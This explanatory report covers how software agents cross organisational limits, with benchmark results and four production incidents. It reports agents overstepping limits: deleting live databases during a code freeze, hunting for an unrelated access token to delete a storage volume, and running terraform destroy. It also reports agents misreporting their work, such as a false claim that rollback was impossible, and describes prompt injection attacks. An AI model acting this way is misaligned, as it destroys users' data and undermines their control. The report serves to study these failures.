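# How software agents recognise organisational boundaries and permission limits

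## The difference between permission and authorisation

A software agent is a language model that pursues a task by calling tools, such as a shell, a database client or a cloud service. Companies use agents to write and release code, cancel stuck jobs, restart services and clear out old files. An agent needs credentials, the passwords and access tokens that a system checks before it runs a command, and they usually give it much more access than any one task requires. A human employee with the same access leaves a colleague's files alone, or avoids changing the live system in the week before a launch, mostly because of instructions and custom. Organisational boundaries are limits like these, which come from instructions, processes or conventions. Often no machine enforces them, so an agent can cross one without being refused.

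*The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) counts a system as an agent only if it does most of its work alone but turns to its principal (the person or organisation it acts for) for critical decisions. The system must also pursue a high-level goal through at least three tool calls of its own, have write access to a computer, and cope with under-specified instructions. Write access makes it harmful for an agent to misread a boundary, and under-specified instructions often lead to that mistake.

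### The agent loop

*Coding Agents Are Guessing* (Ji, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes the working cycle of a coding agent. The model proposes a shell command, a file edit or a call to another program's interface. The harness, the conventional software around the model, runs the proposal and returns the result, which the model uses to propose its next step. This loop repeats until the turn is complete. Depending on its settings, the harness may first ask a person to confirm a step, or pass the step to a permission checker, a separate model or program that approves or blocks it. In fully autonomous modes, the harness runs each step without either check.

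Every call runs under some credential, such as a developer's login or a service account shared by a team. The receiving system checks whether that credential allows the command. It generally has no access to the request given to the agent, so it cannot compare the command with the task.

*Explicit Authorization Scope Improves LLM-Based Permission Checking in Coding Agents* (Yang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) describes a case in which a user asks an agent to delete stale experiment artifacts (files that test runs leave behind) for a range of tickets, without saying whose artifacts. The agent proposes deleting some that belong to another user, and the permission checker approves. Ji, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Permission Gate*, wrote the task for a benchmark of requests with a clear intent and a vague scope. Their answer key lets the user delete only their own artifacts. When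 Yang and colleagues added that rule to the request, the checker blocked the same deletion.

### Permission, authorisation and the space between

*Permitted but Unauthorized* (Kanchi, 2026) defines the distinction using two sets of actions. *P*, the agent's technical permission, contains the actions that the system will let it perform with the credentials it holds. *D*, the agent's authorisation, contains the actions that the principal has assigned or allowed. Access control enforces *P*, while process, review and convention uphold *D*. An out-of-scope action is in *P* but not in *D* (*P* ∖ *D*).

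Suppose Alex's agent searches the store and finds ten stale artifacts in the ticket range, seven of them Alex's and three a colleague's. *P* contains the deletion of every artifact in the store, including these ten. *D* contains only the deletion of Alex's seven. If the agent deletes all ten, the storage system allows this and logs ten ordinary deletions by an account with the right to make them. Someone reading the log could find anything wrong only if they knew what Alex had asked for and who owned the artifacts.

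Researchers disagree somewhat about which actions count as violations. Kanchi counts only actions that change something. In *Overeager Coding Agents*, Qu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) also count unauthorised viewing of sensitive places such as stored keys or a user's command history. They include in *D* whatever the request implicitly allows, which matters a lot in practice. For example, Alex never told the agent to list the contents of the store, yet nobody would object to its doing so. The edge of *D* is therefore partly a matter of interpretation, and two sensible colleagues may draw it in different places. Benchmark designers settle this in advance with an answer key, but people in a workplace often decide only after the agent has acted.

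The word "authorise" can mislead because it has an older meaning in computer security. The glossary of *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (Saltzer and Schroeder, 1975), a standard tutorial, defines authorising as granting access to a principal, the entity inside the system that receives the grant. In that sense, everything in *P* is authorised. The sense that matters for agents is closer to the law of agency, in which one person agrees to act on another's behalf and under the other's control. Zhang, Li and colleagues start from that legal idea in *Act on Your Behalf, Beyond Your Authorization* (2026), and note that being able to delete workspace files does not mean having permission to delete them. They also hold that an agent can overstep without doing damage. In their opening example, a user asks for suggestions about which emails to delete, and the agent deletes a few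 promotions itself. The user loses nothing of value, but the agent has made a decision that belonged to the user.

*Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) distinguishes between what an agent can do, the role its instructions give it, and its operational authority. For example, an agent with the role of research analyst may have a tool that can send orders to a broker. Its role prompt will probably steer it away from placing an order, but the prompt alone cannot prevent it from doing so.

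### The kinds of boundary

In attribute-based access control, a model from the US standards institute NIST, access decisions depend on the subject making the request, the action, the object and the environment. In their study of under-specified instructions, Ji and colleagues note that a request to an agent can leave the action, the object or the environment unspecified, each independently of the others. Organisations also limit actions by time, ownership and purpose, and they keep these limits in very different places.

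A change freeze forbids changes to named systems for a period, unless an exception is approved. In 2025, an agent on the coding platform Replit deleted production records during a freeze. Teams tend to announce a freeze in a release calendar or a chat channel. Some also set a switch in the deployment pipeline, which halts releases through that pipeline but leaves open other routes, such as a direct database connection.

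A scope limit states which things or which kinds of action a task covers. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, an engineering account of the company's coding agent, describes a user who asked for a clean-up of old branches, the parallel versions of a codebase. The agent listed the branches on the remote server, selected those that matched a pattern and issued a delete command, though the user may have meant only the local copies. A scope limit belongs in the ticket or the request, and this request had none.

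Ownership assigns a resource to the person, team or agent entitled to change it. Another of Anthropic's users told an agent "cancel my job", and the agent searched the computing cluster, chose the job with the most similar name and tried to delete it without checking whose it was. For source code, many teams keep a code-owners file, which lists who must review changes to each part of a repository. For running jobs and stored files, the record of ownership may be an owner field, a rota, or only the memory of whoever started the job.

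Environment limits separate test systems from live ones. Anthropic's incident log includes a case in which an agent attempted migrations (changes to a database's structure) on a production database. Often only a name or an address in a configuration file shows which environment a command will reach.

Purpose is the hardest limit to find in writing. One agent hit a login error partway through a task and began searching configuration files for other access tokens. A token it found might well have worked, but somebody had issued it for a different job. The reason for issuing a token may be recorded in an old access request, but often it isn't recorded anywhere.

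All five could bear on Alex's clean-up:

| Boundary | A possible limit on the clean-up | Where the team would probably keep it |
|---|---|---|
| Time | No deletions until Friday's release is out | Release calendar or chat announcement |
| Object | Only the given tickets, and only one software component | The ticket |
| Ownership | Only artifacts that Alex created | Owner field on each artifact |
| Environment | Only the development store | The store's name or a configuration file |
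| Purpose | Delete access is for clearing old test output, not for making room for new jobs | The original access request, or memory |

Alex's request stated only the ticket range, which is typical of the benchmark. Yang and colleagues collected 143 out-of-scope actions from three coding agents, and 132 of them broke only rules that appeared neither in the request nor in anything the tools had returned. Because the benchmark leaves scope vague on purpose, this share does not estimate how often real requests omit their limits. It does show that an agent can be ready to act without having seen any text that states the boundary. Even an owner field does not supply the missing rule, because an artifact that belongs to someone else is out of scope only if the task is limited to Alex's artifacts.

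### Why permission is wider than authorisation

Organisations grant permissions by role and assign work by task. Roles change slowly, while Kanchi describes assignments as changing hourly. A build system's service account can cancel any job in the project, even if today's ticket covers only one pipeline. An incident coordinator can act on the whole queue but is assigned only one incident on the rota. Kanchi argues that no organisation reissues its access policies for every ticket, and that permissions limited to a single task are unachievable at scale. The first claim fairly describes ordinary practice, but the second is more open to question because some designers now build credentials that expire when the task ends.

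Agents also accumulate old permissions, and can keep them long after the consent behind them has lapsed. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of agents that keep memory and state between sessions, found many mechanisms for granting and checking permission but almost none for withdrawing it as circumstances change.

*D* can also change while the agent is working. A colleague may take over a service, or an approver may change their mind, while the agent's credential stays the same. In the experiments in *Temporary Authority, Permanent Effects* (2026), ownership or approval changed partway through a task, and the agents had a tool for looking up the current status. A GPT model used the tool after the change in 34 of 36 runs, and its unauthorised completions fell from 25 to 2. The other models used it in at most half of their runs, and their behaviour changed little.

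### How human staff manage the gap

For decades, people have had permissions that go beyond their authorisation. Kanchi gives the example of an engineer whose login gives access to the live systems and who, without being asked, restarts a service that belongs to a different team. No control blocks the command, but the restart still counts as an incident. It is usually called an unauthorised change, and change management as a whole is based on the assumption that people can do more than they are authorised to do.

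Change management is how an organisation decides on changes to its systems. Typically, an engineer files a request that describes the change, the systems it affects, the proposed time and how to undo it. Someone else reviews the plan, the system's owner approves it, and the engineer makes the change in the agreed window and records the outcome. A freeze is a period when few changes are approved. Code review applies the same idea to software, and the code-owners file lists the people whose reviews count.

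Saltzer and Schroeder called this type of rule a "prescript", something a person must do before gaining access, which makes room for human judgement about whether the access is needed. Many workplace rules are looser still, because the engineer already has the access and could skip the form. They work because staff know about them, expect to answer for ignoring them, and can easily ask when unsure. A new employee would probably message the owner of the three artifacts that are not Alex's before deleting them.

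Agents can also ask what they are allowed to do. Zhang and colleagues ran 286 tasks with a simulated principal who answered questions but never volunteered where the boundary lay. Agents that consulted the principal before finishing overstepped in 14.0% of runs, compared with 21.6% for those that did not. This is a correlation, and agents that ask may just be more careful in other ways, but it fits what we would expect from the human routine.

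### Least privilege

The classic engineering response is to shrink *P*. Saltzer (1973), in *The "Principle of Least Privilege" and Multics*, credits David J. Edwards of the US National Security Agency with the idea that every program should have the least privilege it needs to do its job. Two years later Saltzer and Schroeder made it one of eight design principles for protecting information, and extended it to users as well as programs. Their main reason was that it limits the damage from an accident or error, so the principle does not depend on there being an attacker.

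For Alex's clean-up, least privilege would mean a credential that can delete only Alex's artifacts in the development store. The three mistaken deletions are then outside *P*, and the store rejects them however the agent interprets the request. A warning or a sign-off does not limit the credential in this way. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) notes that a prohibition in the prompt does not create isolation, and that approval does not fix an overbroad credential. If Alex approves a deletion command in which the agent has the pattern slightly wrong, a broad credential lets the command delete whatever matches.

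The narrow credential doesn't fully close the gap, because it can't distinguish Alex's stale artifacts from the others. It also doesn't reflect a message Alex sent this morning asking everyone to keep last week's results until a colleague has compared them. Wherever *D* depends on judgement or recent news, some of *P* will lie outside *D*.

### Neighbouring failures

Anthropic lists four reasons why an agent might take a dangerous action. It may be overeager, understanding the user's goal but taking more initiative than the user would approve. It may make an honest mistake, such as treating a shared resource as a test resource. It may be manipulated by prompt injection, or the model may be pursuing a goal of its own. When a request is well-meaning, agents usually exceed its scope through overeagerness or honest mistakes.

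In prompt injection, a third party plants instructions in a file, web page or tool result, and the agent follows them instead of the user's. *SudoBench* (Siu, Shi and colleagues, 2026) connects this to an old security problem called the confused deputy, in which a program holds authority but cannot tell whose requests it should serve. One remedy it tests is a label on each document that names the author and states whether the system has verified that author. Such a label would not have helped in the artifact clean-up, where the only instruction came from Alex, who was entitled to give it. Stopping prompt injection would also leave the larger problem in place, since Zhang and colleagues found that agents overstepped in 23.5% of runs under benign pressures and 17.6% under malicious injection.

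When a credential is stolen, the wrong party has it, and the owner can respond by revoking it. In an out-of-scope action, the agent uses a credential that somebody gave it or that it found within reach, and no outsider need be involved. The two problems can compound each other. Kanchi cites the Cline project, where an agent that sorted incoming issues shared broad credentials with the release pipeline. An attacker compromised the agent by prompt injection and published an unauthorised package. This was a security attack in the usual sense, but the gap between *P* and *D* allowed it to extend to the release pipeline.

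The line between overstepping and incompetence is less clear. An incompetent agent fails at the task, whereas an overstepping agent may complete it. Qu and colleagues gave four coding agents a casual request to tidy a directory of five files, two of them rubbish and one the only surviving copy of a set of production credentials. Three of the four deleted the credentials. In one run, Claude Code removed every file and still passed the automatic test for success, because the rubbish was gone. More careful reasoning does not seem to be a general cure, since the rate of overstepping in experiments by Zhang and colleagues was 19.3% at low reasoning effort and 19.1% at high. Honest mistakes do overlap with incompetence. An agent that mistakes a colleague's branch for its own could correct the error by checking the owner field, but an agent that knowingly deletes a colleague's branch because it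 is in the way needs a different remedy.

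## Production incidents and the limits they crossed

Overeagerness and honest mistakes both contributed to four incidents in 2025 and 2026 in which agents deleted or disrupted live systems. Each began with ordinary work, unlike the security-test incidents of summer 2026 described in TechTarget's *When AI agents go rogue* (2026). In three cases, the person who ran the agent published an account. For the fourth, at Amazon, the only evidence is what unnamed employees told a newspaper and the company's reply.

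### Replit and SaaStr, July 2025

Jason Lemkin founded SaaStr, a community for people who run software businesses. In July 2025 he was building a database of executives on Replit, where users describe the app they want and an agent writes and runs it. On the ninth day he found that the agent had deleted the live database, which held records on 1,206 executives and at least 1,196 companies.

Lemkin had declared a freeze on code changes and other actions. The limit was also written in an instruction file called replit.md. According to heise online's *Artificial intelligence*, a German news report, the file prohibited changes without explicit permission and required the agent to show every proposed change first. SaaStr adds that Lemkin gave eleven warnings in capital letters. Some of these may not have been about the freeze, because in The Register's *Vibe coding service Replit deleted user's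 production database* (2025) his remark about the warnings follows a complaint that the agent had invented 4,000 records of fictional people.

The agent had almost certainly been given the limit. It quoted the file when Lemkin questioned it, although this shows only that it could read the file by then. On 20 July Lemkin tried again to impose a freeze, and the agent broke it in their first exchange of the day.

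The Replit agent needed no special credential to do the damage. Replit then used a single database for preview, testing and live use, so the access the agent needed for development also reached the live records. By its own account, the agent saw what looked like an empty database and ran `npm run db:push`, a script that typically changes a database's structure to match the code. SaaStr had assumed the environments were separate. In its account, it raises the question of whether it was at fault and explains that nobody there had imagined a single shared database.

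The agent told Lemkin that it had destroyed every version of the database and that a rollback was impossible, but the rollback worked. Lemkin described the app as a demo with real data in it and put his loss at about 100 hours of work. SaaStr's *We've Now Shipped 3 Vibe Coded Apps to Production* later reported that he had no manual backups and no fallback plan. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, called the deletion "unacceptable" and promised a refund and a postmortem in a post that NDTV reproduced. The company also began to separate development databases from live ones.

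### PocketOS, April 2026

PocketOS makes software that car rental firms use to manage their bookings. On Friday 24 April 2026, its founder, Jer Crane, was using the coding agent Cursor, running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, for a routine task in the staging environment, a test copy of the live system. Crane writes in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing* that the agent encountered a credential mismatch and set out to fix it by deleting a volume, a unit of storage at the hosting company Railway. It looked for an access token, found one in a file unrelated to the task, and sent Railway a single deletion request. The volume held the live database and its backups, and the deletion took nine seconds.

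Several limits were relevant to this action, but the agent had seen little text that stated them. The task covered staging only. Crane had created the token to add and remove custom web domains, but his account doesn't mention anywhere the agent could have read that. Cursor's standing rules forbade destructive commands in git, a version-control program, unless the user asked for them. The agent later quoted this rule and an emphatic one against guessing, and it had probably received both before it acted. But deleting a storage volume is not a git command, so the git rule applied only by analogy.

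Crane did not know that a token made for domains could also delete live data, and he says Railway gave no warning when he created it. In Railway's reply, *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, Abdelwahab agrees that the token had the broadest access the company offers, covering everything in the account. Crane says that Railway's tokens cannot be limited by operation, environment or resource. Abdelwahab answers that narrower tokens existed, including one for a single project and environment, but concedes that Railway's process did not make the right choice obvious. Even that narrower token might not have helped, because custom domains usually belong to live services and Abdelwahab does not describe any token that could change domains but not delete volumes.

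The newest backup Crane could reach was three months old. He restored it and spent Saturday helping rental firms reconstruct their bookings from payment records, calendars and emails, while customers arrived to collect cars. Railway later recovered all the data. Abdelwahab explains that the deletion had made the backups look unavailable, and that the company also keeps offsite disaster backups. A person who deleted the same volume through Railway's web dashboard would have had 48 hours to undo the deletion. Railway has since applied the same 48-hour period to deletions requested by programs (*Changelog #0288*, 2026).

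### DataTalks.Club, February 2026

Alexey Grigorev runs DataTalks.Club, which offers free courses in data engineering. He teaches Terraform, a tool that creates servers, networks and databases from a written description. Terraform keeps a list of what it has created in a "state file", and the command `terraform destroy` deletes everything on that list.

On the evening of 26 February 2026, Grigorev was using Claude Code to move another website to Amazon's cloud. To save $5 to $10 a month, he put it in the same Terraform project as the live course platform. The agent advised him to keep the two separate, and he overruled it. He had also changed laptops and left the state file on the old one, so Terraform had no record of the existing resources and planned to build everything again. In Rootly's interview *Hey Claude, where's my database?*, Grigorev recalls that he expected five or six resources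 in the plan and saw about a hundred. The agent was already creating them because he was running it in a mode that skips permission prompts.

Grigorev stopped the agent and asked it to remove the duplicates. He set the limits in the conversation, telling the agent to leave production alone, delete only the new resources and show him the list first. While the agent worked, he copied his old Terraform folder across and pointed the agent to it for comparison. The agent unpacked the folder and replaced the current state file with the old one, which listed the live platform. It then proposed `terraform destroy` as a simpler way to finish the job. Grigorev had not noticed the swap and let the agent go ahead.

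The agent was using Grigorev's cloud access, which covered both projects. The command deleted the network, the servers, and the database along with its automatic backups. The platform held two and a half years of student work. Amazon found a copy that customers could not see and restored it 24 hours after the deletion. Grigorev's *How I Dropped Our Production Database* reports 1,943,200 rows in one recovered table.

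Grigorev had authorised the removal of the duplicates and accepted a command that he believed would do exactly that, so this was not simply a case of an agent defying an order. By then, however, the new state file had changed what the command would delete. Deleting the course platform was still out of scope because his approval covered the action as he understood it.

### Amazon and Kiro, December 2025

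In mid-December 2025, Cost Explorer, which shows Amazon Web Services (AWS) customers what they are spending, was interrupted in one region in mainland China. The Financial Times' *Tech giant blames 'user error, not AI error' for incident in December* cites four people familiar with the matter as saying the interruption lasted 13 hours. Engineers had allowed Kiro, Amazon's coding agent, to make changes, and it chose to "delete and recreate the environment".

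In a published rebuttal, Amazon attributes the interruption to a misconfigured role (a set of permissions that a user or program takes on). Amazon calls the event extremely limited and says no customer asked about it. The rebuttal doesn't address the reported decision to delete and recreate the environment.

The limit in this case was procedural. The newspaper's sources said that a second person would normally approve such changes, but that the engineers did not require it. They also said that Amazon treated its AI tools as an extension of the operator and gave them the same permissions. Amazon told the newspaper that, by default, Kiro asks for authorisation before acting, but that the engineer had "broader permissions than expected". Neither side says where the approval rule was written or whether it appeared in any text Kiro had. Neither reports any lost data. Amazon has since made peer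 review mandatory for access to production.

The two sides also disagree about an earlier incident, which some employees linked to another Amazon coding tool. Amazon called the claim that a second event affected AWS "entirely false" in its rebuttal. A spokesperson later told GeekWire that the event had happened elsewhere in Amazon, so the dispute is about which part of the company it affected.

### Agent fault or access fault

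Lemkin asked how anyone could use a tool in production "if it ignores all orders and deletes your database". Amazon called the Kiro incident "a user access control issue, not an AI autonomy issue". These look like rival accounts of the same thing, but they mostly explain different parts of it. An agent's judgement explains why it attempted an action, while its access explains why the attempt succeeded and how much it destroyed. One way to separate them is to ask what would have been left of each incident if the access had been narrower:

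| Incident | Access that would probably have prevented the loss | What the agent's conduct still has to explain |
|---|---|---|
| Replit | A development database separate from the live one | Changes made during a declared freeze |
| PocketOS | A token that could change domains but not delete volumes | The search for a token, and a deletion that nobody had requested |
| DataTalks.Club | Separate cloud accounts for the two projects | Replacing the state file, then proposing to destroy everything on it |
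| Kiro | A role without the power to delete the environment | The reported choice to delete and recreate it |

The access account explains the losses very well, because in all four cases a plausible restriction would have protected the live system regardless of what the agent was trying to do. It explains the violation of the Replit code freeze less well. Separate databases would have protected the records, but the agent could still have changed code during the freeze. SaaStr makes this point about Replit's planned fixes, and doubts that even a new planning-only mode would truly enforce a freeze. Lemkin could still have complained that the agent ignored orders, though less would have been at stake.

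Amazon argues that the problem with Kiro could also occur with any developer tool or with manual action. A person with the same role could indeed have deleted the environment, but the main question is whether a person would have done so, and neither Amazon nor the Financial Times offers evidence on that. One senior AWS employee called the outages "small but entirely foreseeable" because engineers had let the agent resolve an issue without intervening. The employee blames the engineers for not supervising the agent, but also assumes that its judgement needed supervising.

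In the PocketOS incident, both the user and the vendor blame the agent's behaviour as well as the access and recovery controls. Crane's post, despite its title, proposes remedies that mostly concern access and recovery: confirmation that an agent cannot supply by itself, narrower tokens, and backups stored apart from the original data. He had been running what he regarded as the best model available, with explicit safety rules, and he concluded that rules in a prompt are only advice. Abdelwahab, whose employer had issued the token, puts more weight on the agent's role. He writes that a person running a command knows why they are running it, whereas an agent's interpretation of its task can drift.

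All of these sources have something at stake. Amazon sells both Kiro and the cloud it runs on. Railway sells hosting, so blaming the agent is convenient for the company. Crane had already contacted lawyers. Their accounts may still be accurate, but their stakes are a reason to rely most on what they concede against their own interest, such as Railway's admission about its token process.

Grigorev has the least to gain from his account, since he blames himself. He accepted the proposal to run the command, and says the real problem was a process that let the agent reach production at all. But he also says he would never have unpacked the live state file into that folder and then run the destroy command if he had been working by hand. Fortune (2026) traced the deletion to "a small setup mistake on a new laptop", which is accurate but leaves out the agent's handling of the archive and Grigorev's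 consent. The deletion would not have happened if either had been different.

Sometimes the harness is also at fault. Crane describes a December 2025 case in which a Cursor user typed "DO NOT RUN ANYTHING", and the agent acknowledged the instruction and then ran more commands. He says a member of Cursor's team acknowledged a critical bug in the enforcement of Plan Mode, which is supposed to restrict the agent to reading until the user approves a plan. The agent had misjudged the instruction, and the harness had failed to block the commands.

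Replit, Railway, Amazon and Grigorev each changed access, review or recovery after their incidents. They could make these changes within days, and most of them could not change the model, so the changes do not show that they agreed access was the cause.

### What an agent's confession is worth

Two of the agents wrote admissions that became the most quoted part of each story. Replit's agent wrote that it had "panicked instead of thinking". The Cursor agent wrote that it had guessed the deletion would affect only staging, and that it had violated every principle it was given. Crane presents this statement as "the agent on the record, in writing", but it is weak evidence of what caused the action.

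A language model writes such an answer after the event, working from a conversation that by then contains the command, the damage, the rules and an angry question. Any capable reader, or a different model that took no part in the work, could write a plausible explanation from that material. The agent's explanation may be right, but it could be just as fluent if it were wrong, so its fluency is very weak evidence that it is correct.

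A question about an incident can supply much of the agent's answer. Tom's Hardware's *AI coding platform goes rogue during code freeze* (2025) reports that Lemkin asked the agent whether it had deleted the entire database without permission during a freeze. The agent agreed and elaborated on each point. When Lemkin asked it to score the severity of its actions, it gave itself 95 out of 100.

Replit's agent also wrongly told Lemkin that a rollback was impossible. The Stack pointed out that Replit's quick-start documentation described a rollback that covered database changes. SaaStr says the agent could not read Replit's internal documentation on backups, so it seems to have stated as fact something it had no good way of knowing. Lemkin told Fortune that, knowing what he knows now, he would have challenged it. The same agent claimed in the same conversation to have panicked, and Lemkin could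 not check that claim as he could the one about the rollback.

Some parts of an agent's confession are more useful than others because they can be checked. The Cursor agent wrote that nobody had asked it to delete anything and that it had not read Railway's documentation, and a log of the session would confirm or refute both claims. It also quoted the rules, which shows that it had their text when it wrote the message. But a log of commands cannot confirm that it "guessed", which is a claim about why it acted. The Verge's *PocketOS maker says an AI agent "deleted our production database"* advised readers to be sceptical of such self-reported details.

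The agent may also have exaggerated its disobedience in the confession. It said it had broken a rule about git commands, but that rule did not literally cover what it had done. Readers then pictured an agent that knowingly defied a clear order, though a false belief that the volume belonged to staging would have led to the same request. Defiance and a false belief call for different remedies, and we cannot tell from the confession which one caused the request.

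An agent's statements before it acts are better evidence, though still imperfect. Before running `terraform destroy`, Claude Code told Grigorev that Terraform should remove the resources because Terraform had created them. This is consistent with the agent having lost track of which state file was in place. The exact wording is uncertain because Grigorev's accounts differ. In his written account, the agent calls the command "cleaner and simpler", but in the interview he describes it as complaining that deleting things one by one is boring. The session log could settle the wording. To find the cause, an investigator would need to rerun the situation many times with one thing changed, such as the state file or the instruction about production, and see whether the agent still proposed the command.

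### Why the cases give no failure rate

These news stories cannot establish a failure rate. They cover only some of the failures, and none of them gives the number of agents that worked on live systems in the same months without harming them.

The count of failures is badly skewed toward those that were publicised. Lemkin and Crane posted their stories on X, Grigorev has a newsletter, and the Kiro outage became public because employees talked to a newspaper. In *Postgress volume lost*, a thread on Railway's support forum, a user reported losing a volume on 13 April 2026, eleven days before PocketOS did, through the same kind of request. A Railway employee replied that the deletion was immediate and permanent. It is unclear whether an agent or a person sent the request, and the loss received far less attention. Oversteps that do no damage are even less likely to be reported, because often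 nobody notices them.

Published records also contain mistakes about the incidents they do include. OECD's *Replit AI Coding Tool Deletes Live Production Database and Fakes Data* (2025), an incident monitor entry with AI-generated text, refers to permanent data loss. Hackaday's *Vibe Coding Goes Wrong As AI Wipes Entire Database* reported that Replit had no rollback and that everything was lost, much as the agent had claimed. The AI Incident Database lists the articles from The Register and Tom's Hardware as separate reports of one incident, so counting reports would count the same deletion twice.

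Crane lists several other cases of Cursor agents deleting things against instructions, and sees a clear pattern. His list is good evidence that PocketOS was not a one-off, but it can't show whether such deletions happen once in a thousand sessions or once in ten million. Without those rates, reassurances are equally hard to support. Amazon told the Financial Times that it had seen no evidence that mistakes were more common with AI tools, but it gave no figures for mistakes made with or without them. A fair comparison would need to cover agents and engineers doing similar work with similar access, and include sessions in which nothing went wrong.

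## How limits in the instructions reach the agent

Researchers can count every run in a benchmark, which they can't do with news stories. They can also change one part of an instruction and see whether the agent behaves differently, as Ji and colleagues did with UnderspecBench and Qu and colleagues did with OverEager-Gen.

A limit the principal has in mind affects the agent only if it reaches the agent's context, which is the text the model reads each time it chooses its next step. This text is the model's only record of the session. It usually begins with the system message, which contains standing instructions from the harness, followed by the user's messages, any instruction files in the project, and the results of earlier tool calls.

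Suppose Alex is using an agent to clear out stale artifacts and wants it to leave a colleague's alone. Alex may never say so, or may say "just the old ones", which could describe several sets of artifacts. Or Alex may state the limit clearly in the morning, but the harness may have removed that message by the afternoon to save space.

### Limits that nobody states

People leave most limits unstated because a full list would be very long and their colleagues already know most of it. Nearly all the out-of-scope actions that Yang and colleagues collected broke unstated limits.

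Qu and colleagues tested how much it helps to tell an agent its limits. Each of their OverEager-Gen scenarios gives an agent an ordinary task in an isolated test system and includes traps, which are out-of-scope actions that a program can detect from logs and changed files. The researchers kept a scenario only if a scripted cautious agent triggered fewer traps than a scripted overeager one and an agent could finish the task without triggering any.

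The consent test used 76 scenarios, each with two versions of the prompt that were identical except that one included a "Scope of consent" block stating what the user had authorised. Claude Code running GLM-4.6 never overstepped with the block, but did so in 13 of the 76 scenarios (17.1%) without it. In the same harness, removing the block raised the rate from 3.9% to 15.8% for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and from 3.9% to 21.1% for MiniMax-M2.7.

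The effect nearly disappears in the main set of 500 scenarios, which vary five features at once: prompt style, file layout, the number of distractions, the choice of traps, and how explicitly the prompt states the limit. GLM-4.6 in Claude Code overstepped in 14.4% of scenarios with no stated limit, 12.2% with a hint in a README file, and 11.8% with an explicit statement. The 2.6-point gap between no stated limit and an explicit statement is not statistically significant. With about 167 scenarios in each group, its 95% confidence interval runs from roughly −5 to +10 points, which is compatible with no effect or a moderate one, but not with an effect of 17 points.

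Qu and colleagues attribute the difference to having picked the 76 scenarios by hand, which makes the larger figure an upper bound for cases sensitive to a consent statement. Results on the small set are also less stable. When they repeated the test with a different random seed, MiniMax-M2.7 overstepped in 6.6% of scenarios without the consent block, compared with 21.1% the first time. Stating a limit probably helps, but the benefit seems to depend heavily on the task, and 17 points is a poor general estimate.

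An agent can also cross a limit that is clearly stated. In one scenario, the prompt stated what was out of scope, and one folder held a README labelled "do not delete" next to a database script that the company needed for compliance. GLM-4.6, running in the OpenHands harness, deleted the whole folder as leftover clutter.

### Recognition or a response to wording

Qu and colleagues interpret the consent test as a warning to benchmark designers. They argue that if the prompt spells out the scope, the agent stops inferring boundaries and just matches the text of the declaration. A benchmark that always states the limit would then measure how well the agent reads instructions rather than how well it judges boundaries.

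The test doesn't establish this, because deleting the consent block removes information as well as wording. A careful human contractor would also overstep more often without being told what the client had agreed to. To separate the two explanations, a researcher could keep the information fixed and change only how the prompt expresses it. The README hint in the 500-scenario set comes close to this, but its results are too noisy to be conclusive.

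Whether an agent understands the reasons for a limit matters when the wording doesn't match the real limit. At PocketOS, for example, a rule against destructive git commands did not literally cover the deletion of a storage volume. For many purposes, though, an organisation can write its limits down and needn't care whether the agent understands the reasons for them, as long as it reliably obeys them.

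Some evidence suggests that agents do more than react to the presence of a prohibition. In *Governance Decay*, Chen (2026) tested seven models on nine rules, such as never sending email outside the company's domain and never spending more than $100. The agents took the forbidden action in 47% of sessions when the context contained no rule, and in none when the rule was visible. Chen also gave three of the models permitted requests of the same kinds, such as an email to an internal address or a purchase under the limit, and they carried out 90% of them. So the models were mostly applying the rule to each case, although they refused a few requests they should have carried out. But the rule's wording clearly allowed or clearly forbade every request, so the results provide little evidence about whether an agent would extend a rule to a case that its author had not thought of, which is what the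 Cursor agent needed to do.

### Limits stated ambiguously

UnderspecBench covers the case where the user gives an instruction that leaves something open. It has 69 task families, each a routine operation such as deleting stale branches, rolling back a release or silencing an alert. Ji and colleagues based each family on a documented incident, a known vulnerability or the documented behaviour of a tool. Within a family, the environment and the correct action stay the same, and only the instruction changes. It varies in three ways:

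- Intent has four levels, from a fully specified action to a vague wish.
- The target also has four levels. The clearest names a unique resource, and the vaguest uses a phrase such as "the old one" that fits several.
- Blast radius has two levels, a contained surface and a shared or production one where a mistake would affect other people and be hard to undo.

Each task has 4 × 4 × 2 = 32 versions, which makes 2,208 prompts in all. The agents ran without asking for confirmation of individual actions. After each run, a program compared the state of the system with a list of the changes the agent was supposed to make. A run counts as a safe success only if the agent made the intended changes and no others. It counts as an overstep if the agent changed the wrong object or went beyond the authorised scope, for example by using a broader command than the task needed.

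Ambiguity about the target causes by far the most harm. Among runs in which the agent acted, safe success falls from 67.9% with a named target to 8.6% with the vaguest one, while the share of runs that act on a wrong target rises from 9.6% to 75.1%. Vague intent reduces safe success less, from 50.9% to 29.4%. If the instruction names exactly one branch, an agent can often work out what the user wants done with it.

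The test's design explains part of the fall to 8.6%. If a phrase fits several objects and the answer key accepts only one, most guesses will be wrong, whoever makes them. It is more informative that the agents still acted in 59.5% of runs with the vaguest target, compared with 70.9% with a named one. Combined with the success rates, these figures imply that roughly 5 of every 100 runs with the vaguest target ended in a safe success, 54 in an overstep and the rest in no action. The figures are pooled across the five agents tested and lean towards the most active one.

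Blast radius barely changed what the agents did. They acted in 65.5% of runs on contained surfaces and 64.0% on shared or production ones, and the safe success rates among those runs were 42.4% and 43.0% respectively. A sensible engineer would hesitate more before changing a production system on a vague request. The comparison is fairly weak, though, because it has only two levels and the researchers changed only the wording of the request. An agent that inspected the container would have found the same files and services in both cases.

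How far an action reaches also depends on what kind of thing the agent changes. Agents exceeded the authorised scope in 14.4% of runs on work-tracking tasks, such as closing issues, but in 59.8% of runs on deployment and traffic control. A change to a routing rule or an alerting policy can affect services the user never mentioned, even if they named the right object. The rate was 77.2% for infrastructure and monitoring tasks, but Ji and colleagues advise treating that result as a trend rather than a precise estimate.

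The paper's abstract reports that 55.8–67.8% of runs violated at least one boundary. This range in fact applies only to runs in which the agent acted. Every such run is either a safe success or an overstep, so the two rates add up to the share of runs with an action, and dividing the overstep rate by that sum gives the headline figure:

| Harness and model | Safe success, % of all runs | Overstep, % of all runs | Acted, % of all runs | Overstep, % of runs that acted | Asked the user, % of all runs |
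|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenCode, Claude Haiku 4.5 | 19.8 | 27.9 | 47.7 | 58 | 38.3 |
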